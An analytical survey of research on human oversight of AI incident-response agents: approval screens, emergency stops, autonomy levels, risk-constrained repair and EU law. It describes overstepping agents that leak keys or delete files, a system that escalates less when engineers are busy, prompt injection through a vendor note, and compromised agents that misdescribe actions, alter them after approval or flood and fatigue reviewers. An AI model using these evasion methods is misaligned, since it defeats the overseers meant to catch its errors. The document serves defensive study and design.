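Delaying a message is safer than trying to compensate for it after it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outgoing messages until software has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may leak the key. The researchers built 45 workflows with risks of this kind. Cordon caught the problem before any harmful effect in all 45, while their versions of existing defences caught 14.

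Cordon delays any action that affects an outside service until the agent finishes. This works better for messages than for repairs, because an agent has to see what a restart did before it can choose the next step. Some messages are also too urgent to delay, since the on-call team shouldn't have to wait for the agent to finish before hearing about the incident.

### Repairing an agent's own errors

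Stratus undoes repairs that raise the severity score. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has an agent look for specific kinds of damage after its own actions. Each of its rules names a tool, describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and gives steps for containing and repairing it. In one example, an agent in a simulated household pours coffee over a television. The rule for pouring makes the agent check the room, and the agent then switches off the television and cleans up the spill. Finally, it abandons its original task and writes a new rule that blocks similar plans.

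The tests used GPT-5 agents that wrote and ran code, did simulated household tasks or used a browser. None of them worked on live infrastructure. Adding up the paper's categories gives these totals:

| Setting | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 |
| Simulated household | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The code total is low because Xiao and colleagues counted repairs in only seven of the 25 categories and treated the others as irreversible. AIR repaired all 122 incidents in those seven categories, but the other 445 incidents have no repair result. AIR detected all eight incidents in which the agent deleted sensitive files, but it could not restore the files. It wrote rules that prevented each of the eight from recurring.

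Written repair steps helped. When the agents had to work out their own repairs, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household tests and from 98% to 77% in the browser tests. The 98% leaves out three incidents that AIR did not detect. Researchers wrote the steps used in the main tests. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, some were impossible, such as "restore deleted file".

The new rules also reduced repeat incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 risky code tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. Because the tasks were repeated, this is weak evidence that the rules prevent unfamiliar errors. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, though the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. Xiao and colleagues report no false-alarm test for code, the setting closest to operations, and don't say how often the new rules block harmless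 plans.

That last gap matters for incident response because an agent may write a rule against restarts after one makes an outage worse, and the next outage may need a restart. An engineer should review a new rule before it takes effect, as with any other change to the policy. AIR also adds delay. It took 7 to 12 seconds on average to check for an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to repair one. Safe household tasks took 44% longer.

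### Stopping half-finished work

An emergency stop can cause an outage if it interrupts a task partway through. Suppose an agent is replacing faulty checkout servers. It takes the old ones out of service, starts new ones and then sends them traffic. If an operator stops it between the first and last steps, customers have no checkout at all. Starting the new servers first would be safer, but not every task can be reordered so easily.

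Engineers have to decide in advance what a stop does to each kind of action. The agent could finish the current step, reverse the steps already taken or leave everything as it is. A site can usually be left for a while with only some of its traffic moved elsewhere, but a change to a database's structure usually can't be left partway through, because the program that uses the database may not work with a half-changed structure.

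In the DNS failure at AWS, deleting the active plan left the system so inconsistent that none of the DNS programs could apply a later plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS then disabled the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. This prevented a repeat, but the programs normally update DNS when hardware fails or new capacity arrives, so somebody has to do that work while they are off.

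An emergency stop that blocks every change by an agent would also block the undo agent in a system like Stratus, so the operator should be able to halt new repairs and still run the undo. The stop also has to release the agent's locks or transfer them to the operator. Otherwise, she can't make the repair herself.

Ending the agent's process may not cancel requests that the cloud has already accepted. A deletion may continue for minutes after the agent has stopped and its token has expired. Google's Actuation Agent tracks long-running operations, which at least makes it possible to find the unfinished ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that the Red Button can pause these operations, but they don't say what condition a pause leaves the service in.

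Li and colleagues log each action and mark it as incomplete or complete, so that software can recover after an interruption. An incomplete entry is ambiguous, because the action may have succeeded before the reply was lost. Repeating "add ten copies" could therefore add twenty, while "set the number of copies to 40" is safe to repeat.

The log has to be kept outside the agent's own memory. As *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world. If an agent is restarted from a copy saved before it sent a request, it has no memory of sending the request and may send it again.

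The stop control also needs to keep working when other systems fail. During the S3 outage, AWS could not update the entries for individual services on its public status page for two hours, because the page's administration console depended on S3. A stop button that depends on the platform under repair could fail in the same way.

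## Deciding which actions need a person

A stop button helps only once an agent has begun to act, so for some actions a company will want a person to decide beforehand. If every action needs approval, the operator has to study each repair almost as closely as if she were making it herself, and users wait while she does. Without any approval step, nobody checks the agent's diagnosis before a repair based on it reaches the live service. A company can choose in advance which kinds of action need approval, have software decide on the spot by estimating the risk of each repair, or do some of both, as Google does.

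### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a stated division of work between people and software. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | software | person | person | person | person |
| L1, assisted | software | software | person | person | person |
| L2, partial | software | software | person | software | person |
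| L3, high | software | software | software | software | person |
| L4, full | software | software | software | software | software |

Suppose a new release breaks checkout. At L1, the agent reports that the release is the probable cause, and the operator rolls it back. At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and runs it once she approves. At L3, it rolls back by itself and often notifies her. If the rollback doesn't help, an L3 agent leaves the next step to her, while an L4 agent tries another repair and keeps working on the incident until the service is stable.

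Google's tool for suggesting a probable cause works at L1. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, so a level applies to a kind of action in a kind of incident rather than to the whole agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how Google separates "critical" from "minor", and they don't report any system at L4. But the border between L3 and L4 is blurred, because AI Operator already starts a new investigation when its first repair fails, which is close to their description of L4.

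Google wants more evidence at each successive level. L1 requires only that the tools exist and engineers use them. L2 requires confidence that the agent proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. To reach L3 in a specific, well-bounded scenario, the agent needs a sustained and statistically significant success rate on past incidents whose correct answers human experts have verified. It must name the exact repair, such as the program and version to roll back; general advice to roll back does not count. For L4, it must also handle incidents that take several dependent steps.

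Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the success rate that L3 requires, but a strict standard would take a lot of evidence. An agent would need to make 299 repairs without an error before a company could be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For a kind of incident that happens once a week, that would take nearly six years. If the standard were one in 20, 59 error-free repairs would be enough. Frequent, simple faults can therefore qualify for L3 fairly soon, while rare ones may never do so. A new version of the model may also behave differently, which makes the old record weaker evidence.

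If the Actuation Agent finds an elevated risk score or an abnormal state in production, it automatically downgrades the L3 request to L2 and holds it for a person to approve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many requests Google's system downgrades, or how many of those the engineers then refuse. A high refusal rate would suggest the downgrade picks out bad repairs, whereas a rate near zero could mean the requests were harmless or nobody read them properly.

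### Repair as a constrained decision

Software can also weigh each repair against not making it. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to do this. It receives a diagnosis and a list of candidate repairs, and can execute one, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. GuardedAct, by contrast, chooses only between running an action and asking a person. Doing nothing is worth including as an option, since SWARM, the network simulator described earlier, often chose it.

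The system tries to repair as many incidents as possible while keeping the false remediation rate under a limit. This rate is the share of decisions in which the system executes a repair that fails or makes the incident worse. Formally, it chooses actions to

maximise E[Σ *γᵗrₜ*] subject to E[Σ *γᵗcₜ*] ≤ *ε*

At each step *t*, the reward *r* is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a repair that fails or does harm. The cost *c* is 1 for a failed or harmful repair and 0 otherwise. E means expected value, *γ* gives later steps less weight, and *ε* is the limit the company sets. Without the limit, enough successful repairs could make up for any number of bad ones.

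Before it compares the candidates, the system calculates three risks for each:

- **Blast radius** is the predicted share of all services that the action will disturb within 60 seconds. The system learns from past actions how disturbances spread through the dependency map.
- **Poor reversibility** is 1 minus the predicted chance that a rollback will succeed in time. This prediction depends on the situation as well as the action, which avoids the fixed values that weaken GuardedAct's score.
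- **Model uncertainty** is the disagreement among five models, each trained on a different random sample of past incidents, about whether the action will work. Disagreement suggests an unfamiliar case. Agreement is weaker evidence, since five models trained on the same history can share a mistake.

Each risk has its own threshold, and the system rejects an action that exceeds any of them. With a single combined score, a small blast radius could offset the risk that an action can't be undone. In Dai and colleagues' example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a 0.25 chance of rollback, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache. The thresholds vary with the state of the system, and Dai and colleagues do not explain how they set them.

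The system then ranks the remaining actions, partly by how well similar repairs worked in the eight most similar past incidents. It executes the best one if its expected value is higher than that of asking a person. In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service, and the runbook called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, just above the threshold of 0.55. A slightly higher threshold would have allowed it. The system instead drained the service's connections without asking anyone, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

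### Results on a test application

Dai and colleagues used Train Ticket, a research application with 41 services, and introduced faults of 11 kinds, one service at a time. They ran candidate repairs in isolated replicas and recorded whether the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. This gave 8,320 records from 1,664 faults, of which they kept 15% for the final test. The last column of the table below is the false remediation rate divided by the share of decisions that the system did not escalate. This column is not in the paper.

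| | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Escalated | False remediation among decisions not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Three risks, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

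The fall from 18.3% to 11.2% is much less impressive once escalations are taken into account. Under the formula, an escalated decision cannot count as a false remediation, so the rate falls whenever the system escalates more. If the published rates follow that definition, a runbook that passed a random 36.5% of its decisions to a person would have scored about 11.6%, and the full system was wrong about as often as the runbook when it did not escalate.

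The share of incidents resolved has a similar problem, because it includes repairs that people made after an escalation. The full system made 63.5% of decisions without escalating, so it could have resolved at most 63.5% of incidents unaided, while the runbook resolved 76.1%. Dai and colleagues do not report how many of the escalated cases people repaired.

There is better evidence that the system can distinguish risky repairs from safe ones. When Dai and colleagues adjusted five trained systems to escalate about 34% of decisions each, the full system had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. Tightening the limit from 20% to 5% also helped by more than the extra escalations can explain, since the false remediation rate among decisions not escalated fell from about 20% to 15%. The system also performed fairly well with bad diagnoses. When the researchers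 replaced a tenth of the diagnoses with random ones, its false remediation rate rose to 12.8%, while the runbook's rose to 20.6%.

Dai and colleagues call the limit a hard requirement, but their system exceeded it in testing. It reached 11.2% when trained with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. Training enforces the limit only on average and only on past data, and the researchers acknowledge that this is no formal guarantee. A company that needs a firm limit could count failed repairs in operation and return the agent to L2 when there are too many.

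The decisions in the training data also came from a program rather than real operators. The program chose plausible repairs most of the time and random ones a quarter of the time. Real operators' mistakes are less random. For example, they may keep restarting a service because that worked last month, and a system that learned from their records could copy the habit.

### When the operator is busy

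The estimated value of asking a person depends on how sure the diagnosis is, how serious the incident is and how busy the on-call engineer is. A heavier workload lowers that value, making the agent more likely to act alone. The system escalated 27.8% of decisions to a person at a workload of 0.5 on Dai and colleagues' scale, but only 2.8% at 0.8.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. An engineer already handling two incidents may take ten minutes to reach a request about a third, and may then approve it without reading it. Asking her would prolong the outage and add little safety. The three risk thresholds also still apply, so the agent can't run an action that exceeds any of them. However, these thresholds depend on the state of the system, which includes the workload.

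The case against giving the agent more freedom when engineers are busy is stronger. Engineers are often busy because many services are failing at once, and Dai and colleagues tested only one fault at a time. In a large outage, the agent would therefore have the most freedom in conditions unlike any it was trained on, with the fewest people watching. Anyone able to trigger false alarms could also weaken supervision by keeping engineers busy. Google's rule does the opposite. An abnormal state in production sends an L3 request back to a person, and operators can use the Red Button to withdraw L3 from every agent. Dai and colleagues do not report false remediation separately for busy periods, so their tests do not show how much harm their rule does.

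It is also unclear why the system learned this rule. The escalation step's training labels record only whether a simulated operator's repair failed, and nothing in the described set-up made repairs work better when the operator was busy. But the simulated operators escalated more of their uncertain cases as their workload grew, so the repairs they still made under a heavy workload were probably the safer ones. A system trained on those repairs could wrongly learn to treat a heavy workload as a sign that acting is safe. The escalation rate also fell under load, from 37.1% to 7.2%, in the version with a fixed escalation threshold, so the adaptive threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

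Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when an approver gets tired. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%:

*reliability* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *requests so far* − *C*))

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be difficult. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or the reviewer was tired.

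| Requests before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating all actions is less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. If a guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, and the malicious action becomes the 45th. That is 20 more than the reviewer's capacity of 25, so the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it.

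Turan's result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, and Turan states that it follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real engineer can rest between incidents. An on-call engineer may rarely see 25 requests in a night, and the consumers in Yan's study approved most excessive actions after far fewer questions. The model is useful mainly as a warning that each unnecessary request can make reviewers less careful with the necessary ones.

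That warning gives little support to Dai and colleagues' rule. Turan's safer policy uses a higher threshold from the start, which keeps harmless requests away from the reviewer even before she is tired. A company can do the same by reviewing its past approvals on a quiet day and dropping the approval requirement for actions that nobody ever needed to refuse. The remaining actions should still need a person when the operator is busy. A heavy workload is a good reason to call in a second engineer, and the company needs a separate rule for what the agent should do if nobody answers.

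People may still disagree about which actions belong on the list. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe in a "pragmatic" role but only 45 in a "cautious" one. The difference comes from how much risk each role tolerates, though human reviewers may disagree more or less than this. The company should decide in advance how much risk to accept, so that the list doesn't depend on who is on call.

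### What developers want to approve

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed a July 2025 survey that asked 860 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to help and what they did not want it to handle. In the part on infrastructure and operations, 101 people gave substantive answers. They wanted AI to gather logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and they wanted human approval for:

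- repairs and recovery actions that affect production
- rollbacks and emergency decisions
- deployments, patches and upgrades
- changes to security policies or settings
- replies to customers

They wanted automated workflows to exclude any action that is irreversible or could lose data. One developer wrote that AI should get no permission "to do anything but read and alert." These limits mostly correspond to L1 or L2 in Google's terms, and they rule out the L3 repairs that AI Operator already makes in minor incidents.

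Rollbacks show the disagreement most clearly. GuardedAct runs every configuration rollback without human approval. One developer in the survey listed rollbacks among the high-risk actions that need human judgment about context. The developer has the better argument when many changes have gone out since the earlier version. If the faulty release went out ten minutes ago and nothing has followed it, a person has much less context to judge. A company could let the agent roll back by itself in that case and require approval in all others.

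These are stated preferences from volunteers at one company. The question invited people to name limits, and Choudhuri and colleagues do not count how many asked for each one. Language models sorted the answers into themes, which two researchers reviewed. The survey is also more than a year old, and agents have improved since. Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that better models will change these views, because developers set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle. The developers wanted to remain responsible for the result. They also objected to rubber-stamp approval, so adding approval steps would not satisfy them unless people had time to use those steps.

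### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

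Article 14 requires people to approve individual actions only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An L3 repair agent could therefore comply without such approval if its operators can follow, override and stop it. Stopping it safely may be the hardest requirement to meet when a repair is half finished.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this between the system's provider and the company that uses it. The provider has to make that awareness possible, but the company using the system sets the shifts and workload, which probably affect an approver at three in the morning more than a warning in the manual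 does.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that stand-alone systems already in use before December 2027 will mostly remain exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them.

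Many operations agents will probably never come under Article 14. The most relevant high-risk category is critical infrastructure, which includes cloud computing, data centres and the DNS. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this category. The AI must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property, and an EU member state must have formally identified the organisation using it as critical. An agent that restarts a shop's checkout service meets neither condition. An agent that repairs a large cloud provider's database service may meet the second but probably not the first, because a failed database does not usually put the building at risk.

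The Commission's examples support the same conclusion. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, whereas systems that manage trouble tickets or predict network load are not. None of the examples for digital infrastructure is an agent that changes live services, so some doubt remains about how such an agent would be classified. An agent that supervises a fire or cooling system in real time would be much closer to the high-risk threshold than one that restarts software.

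Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding law, an approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change what the system is for. Dividing the work among several agents does not either, because the Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

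### Industrial control systems

Physical safety is the main concern in operational technology, the computer systems that control equipment such as pumps and power switches. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart, and nine agencies from seven countries published it. On its official web page, the agencies warn that AI models of a physical process can drift from reality over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. According to a library summary, the document also emphasises clear processes for keeping people involved in decisions.

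Both warnings apply to software repair as well, but mistakes with physical equipment are harder to undo. An engineer can often roll back a bad release, but a burst pipe has to be repaired. A data centre contains both software and physical equipment. If an agent has restarted web services safely for a year, that is good evidence for letting it restart more of them, but very little for letting it adjust the cooling without asking.

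## What an approver needs to see

An approval step is almost worthless if the request the operator receives is badly designed. At PocketOS, a request that showed only the volume's identifier could have led Crane to approve the deletion without knowing what he would lose.

An informed approval depends on what the request contains, whether the approver reads it, and whether the software then carries out the action she saw. Research on these questions is recent, and nearly all of it concerns coding assistants and office work.

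### Approving without judging

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to people's files. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking (nicknamed "YOLO mode"), and in 31 the approval request contained too little information to judge. Six reports involved both.

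In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex requests permission to run a short script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The script changes one word, but the user has to work that out from the code. The user can also choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file. Shorter commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

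Zhong and colleagues argue that people who face hundreds of uninformative requests in a session end up allowing everything. Security researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue." Public complaints can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report prompts that worked.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

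Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That may reflect fatigue, but the rate alone can't show it, because careful users should also approve most requests if most are harmless.

Survey answers are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected self-reports and logs from the same 16 people. Beforehand, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts. But in test tasks with an ordinary choice of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of decisions. They may have been more careful because researchers were recording them, or the tasks may have been too short for the prompts to become a nuisance. The logs don't show whether anyone read the prompts.

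People are also poor judges of their own checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that passed all the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't.

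These were programming tasks rather than approvals, but they suggest that an extra "Are you sure?" box would achieve little, because people who miss a problem are usually confident they haven't. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert for a while. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

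### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 people to study actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

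The first interface showed a short description of the pending action. The second added the exact tool call. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. Directly above the buttons, it showed that the agent would be sending the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. It highlighted the log entries that supported this statement, and participants could open them. It didn't label the action a violation, so participants still had to compare the action with the instruction themselves.

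Twenty people used each interface. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for a total of 960 decisions. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more effort.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
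| Exact tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Organising the same facts by consequence cut them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may make no difference. It is still worth trying, because it doesn't seem to make the approver's job harder. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and their workload was much the same.

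People using the ledger still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, there were 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with the log and 7 out of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

People also refused more harmless actions as the requests grew more detailed. Half the actions in the study were unsafe, far more than an operator should normally see. If only one in 100 were unsafe and refusal rates stayed the same, the ledger's users would refuse about 18 harmless actions for every unsafe one. During an outage, each harmless action refused would delay a repair. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably refuse less often, which would reduce these delays but let more unsafe actions through.

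Participants always saw correct statements about consequences. In a real system, software has to work those statements out. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately, without people, using a monitor that records an agent's tool calls and tracks which files came from which. For each action, the monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe test cases, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases.

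The researchers then let the monitor block every violation and every unknown. An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52 without the monitor, and one running on Qwen3 8B did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs than it had without the monitor. Both are small models, from 2024 and 2025. But when part of the records was missing, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with complete records, and blocking unknowns cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. This is worrying for incident response, because monitoring data often disappears during an outage.

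The interface study also differs from incident response. Its participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, with no live incident to resolve. An on-call engineer knows her system far better than they knew these scenarios, but she may be tired and in a hurry. The percentages therefore can't predict how often she would approve a bad repair, but they are a good reason to include the exact action, the relevant history and the standing instruction in the approval request she sees.

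### Binding an approval to one action

Even a well-judged approval is useless if the software then does something else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten programs that developers use to build and run agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where this could be tested, the action could be changed between approval and execution. In five mechanisms, rolling the agent's run back to an earlier point allowed the same action to run twice on one approval.

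The remedy is effect binding, which ties an approval to one exact tool call. Kodathala and colleagues built a version called ASU, and it works as follows:

1. The agent sends its tool call to an enforcement point, which writes the call in a standard form and stores it.
2. The enforcement point computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. It builds the approval screen from the stored call, not from the agent's description, and sends it to the approver's phone.
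4. If she approves, the phone signs the digest with a key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The enforcement point checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

If the agent submits different arguments, the digest no longer matches the approved one and nothing runs. Each approval works once and has an expiry time.

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU against attacks by a compromised agent. Every approver was a simulation or a language model, so the results don't measure how often people catch an attack. This limitation matters little for attacks made after approval. When an approval covered a whole session, changing the arguments afterwards or reusing the approval always worked, but neither ever worked under ASU.

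Having ASU build the approval screen matters much more when the agent misdescribes its action before the approval. A simulated approver that compared the request with the task let 54% of such attacks through when the agent wrote the description, and 3% when ASU built the screen. Another simulated approver, which believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen included it, let 54% through even with ASU, and 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. These figures follow from the researchers' assumptions about approvers, but they show that a trustworthy screen can't protect someone who reads only the agent's account.

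Because some companies now let a model approve actions, the researchers also gave 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests to 15 language models, nearly all released in 2026. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw ASU's screen. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but added an outsider as a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which left out the outsider, and all 15 refused the full version. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests on ASU's screen, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would be about 2%.

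Approval for a repair has to be bound to the state of the system as well as to the tool call's arguments. Suppose an operator approves moving traffic to another site, and five minutes later that site loses half its servers. The tool call is identical and its digest still matches, but the action is now dangerous. The approval therefore has to lapse when the system changes in a way that would have affected the decision. It can't lapse at every change, because traffic varies from second to second and no approval would last long enough to use. The request therefore needs explicit conditions, such as a maximum load on the receiving site. The enforcement point should check them immediately before the action, while it holds the lock on the service. If a condition fails, the new request should highlight what has changed, so that the operator doesn't have to read everything again.

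A large outage may also produce many requests at once. In five of the programs Kodathala and colleagues tested, a single agent turn could leave 20 approvals waiting, and none of the mechanisms they could measure limited the number. ASU shows one request per session at a time, merges duplicates and locks an agent out after three refusals. With a simulated approver who sometimes makes mistakes, these limits cut the success rate of flooding attacks from 100% to between 45% and 60%. During an incident, however, an agent whose first three proposals were wrong may still find the right repair on the fourth, so it would be better to alert the operator than to lock the agent out.

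### A request to move traffic

In this constructed example, an online shop runs its checkout service at two sites, East and West. At 14:02, a fifth of the requests at East begin to fail. The agent investigates, and at 14:12 it asks for approval to move half of East's traffic to West.

| Part of the request | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Predicted effect | Half of East's checkout traffic moves to West, which will then run at 86% of its current capacity. Failures should fall from about 1,200 to about 600 a second. |
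| Exact change and target | Service: checkout. From: East. To: West. Share of East's traffic: 50%. |
| Standing limit | No site may go above 90% of capacity. |
| Evidence | East is failing 20% of 6,000 requests a second. West is failing 0.1% of 9,000. (Links to both graphs.) |
| Earlier events that matter | At 13:30, maintenance took a fifth of West's servers out of service, cutting its capacity from 17,500 to 14,000 requests a second. |
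| Undo plan | Send the traffic back to East, which takes about a minute. Customers who lose their baskets in the move will not get them back. |
| Alternatives | Move all of East's traffic: West would reach 107% of capacity. Roll back East's 13:51 release: about 12 minutes. Do nothing: failures continue at the present rate. |
| Unknown | The cause of the fault. Whether the same requests would also fail at West. The load on the payments database that both sites share, which has sent no data since 14:06. |
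| Expiry | 14:17, or earlier if the shift would take West above 90% of capacity, or if anyone else moves traffic or starts a deployment. |

The row on earlier events serves the same purpose as the ledger's consequence statement. West could normally take all of East's traffic, so an operator who knows the site well might wonder why the agent proposes moving only half. The row shows her that the maintenance at 13:30 is the reason. In a full log, she would have to find that entry among hundreds and calculate its effect herself.

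The enforcement point should fill in the exact change, the measurements and the capacity figures from the stored call and from monitoring. The agent can write the alternatives and its theory of the cause in a separate area labelled as the agent's. Kodathala and colleagues recommend hiding the agent's explanation until the approver opens it. That makes sense for an email, but the approver can't tell whether a repair will help without knowing the agent's theory of the cause. Links to the graphs at least let her check that theory.

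The screen should show clearly when data is missing. If it showed the database's load as zero, or left it out, the approver might assume that the database had room to spare. She may also know something about the unknowns that the agent doesn't. For example, she may know that one customer's malformed orders are crashing checkout at East, in which case moving those orders to West would crash checkout there as well.

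An approval request this long takes time to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people spent about 17 seconds longer on the ledger than on a short description. In this example, the shift would prevent 600 failed requests a second, so a 17-second delay would let about 10,000 more fail. But if a bad shift made West fail a fifth of its 12,000 requests a second for two minutes before somebody reversed it, about 288,000 would fail. The extra reading would reduce total failures if it prevented at least one bad shift in every 28 approval requests. For a smaller action with an instant undo, the same calculation could favour a shorter approval request or none at all.

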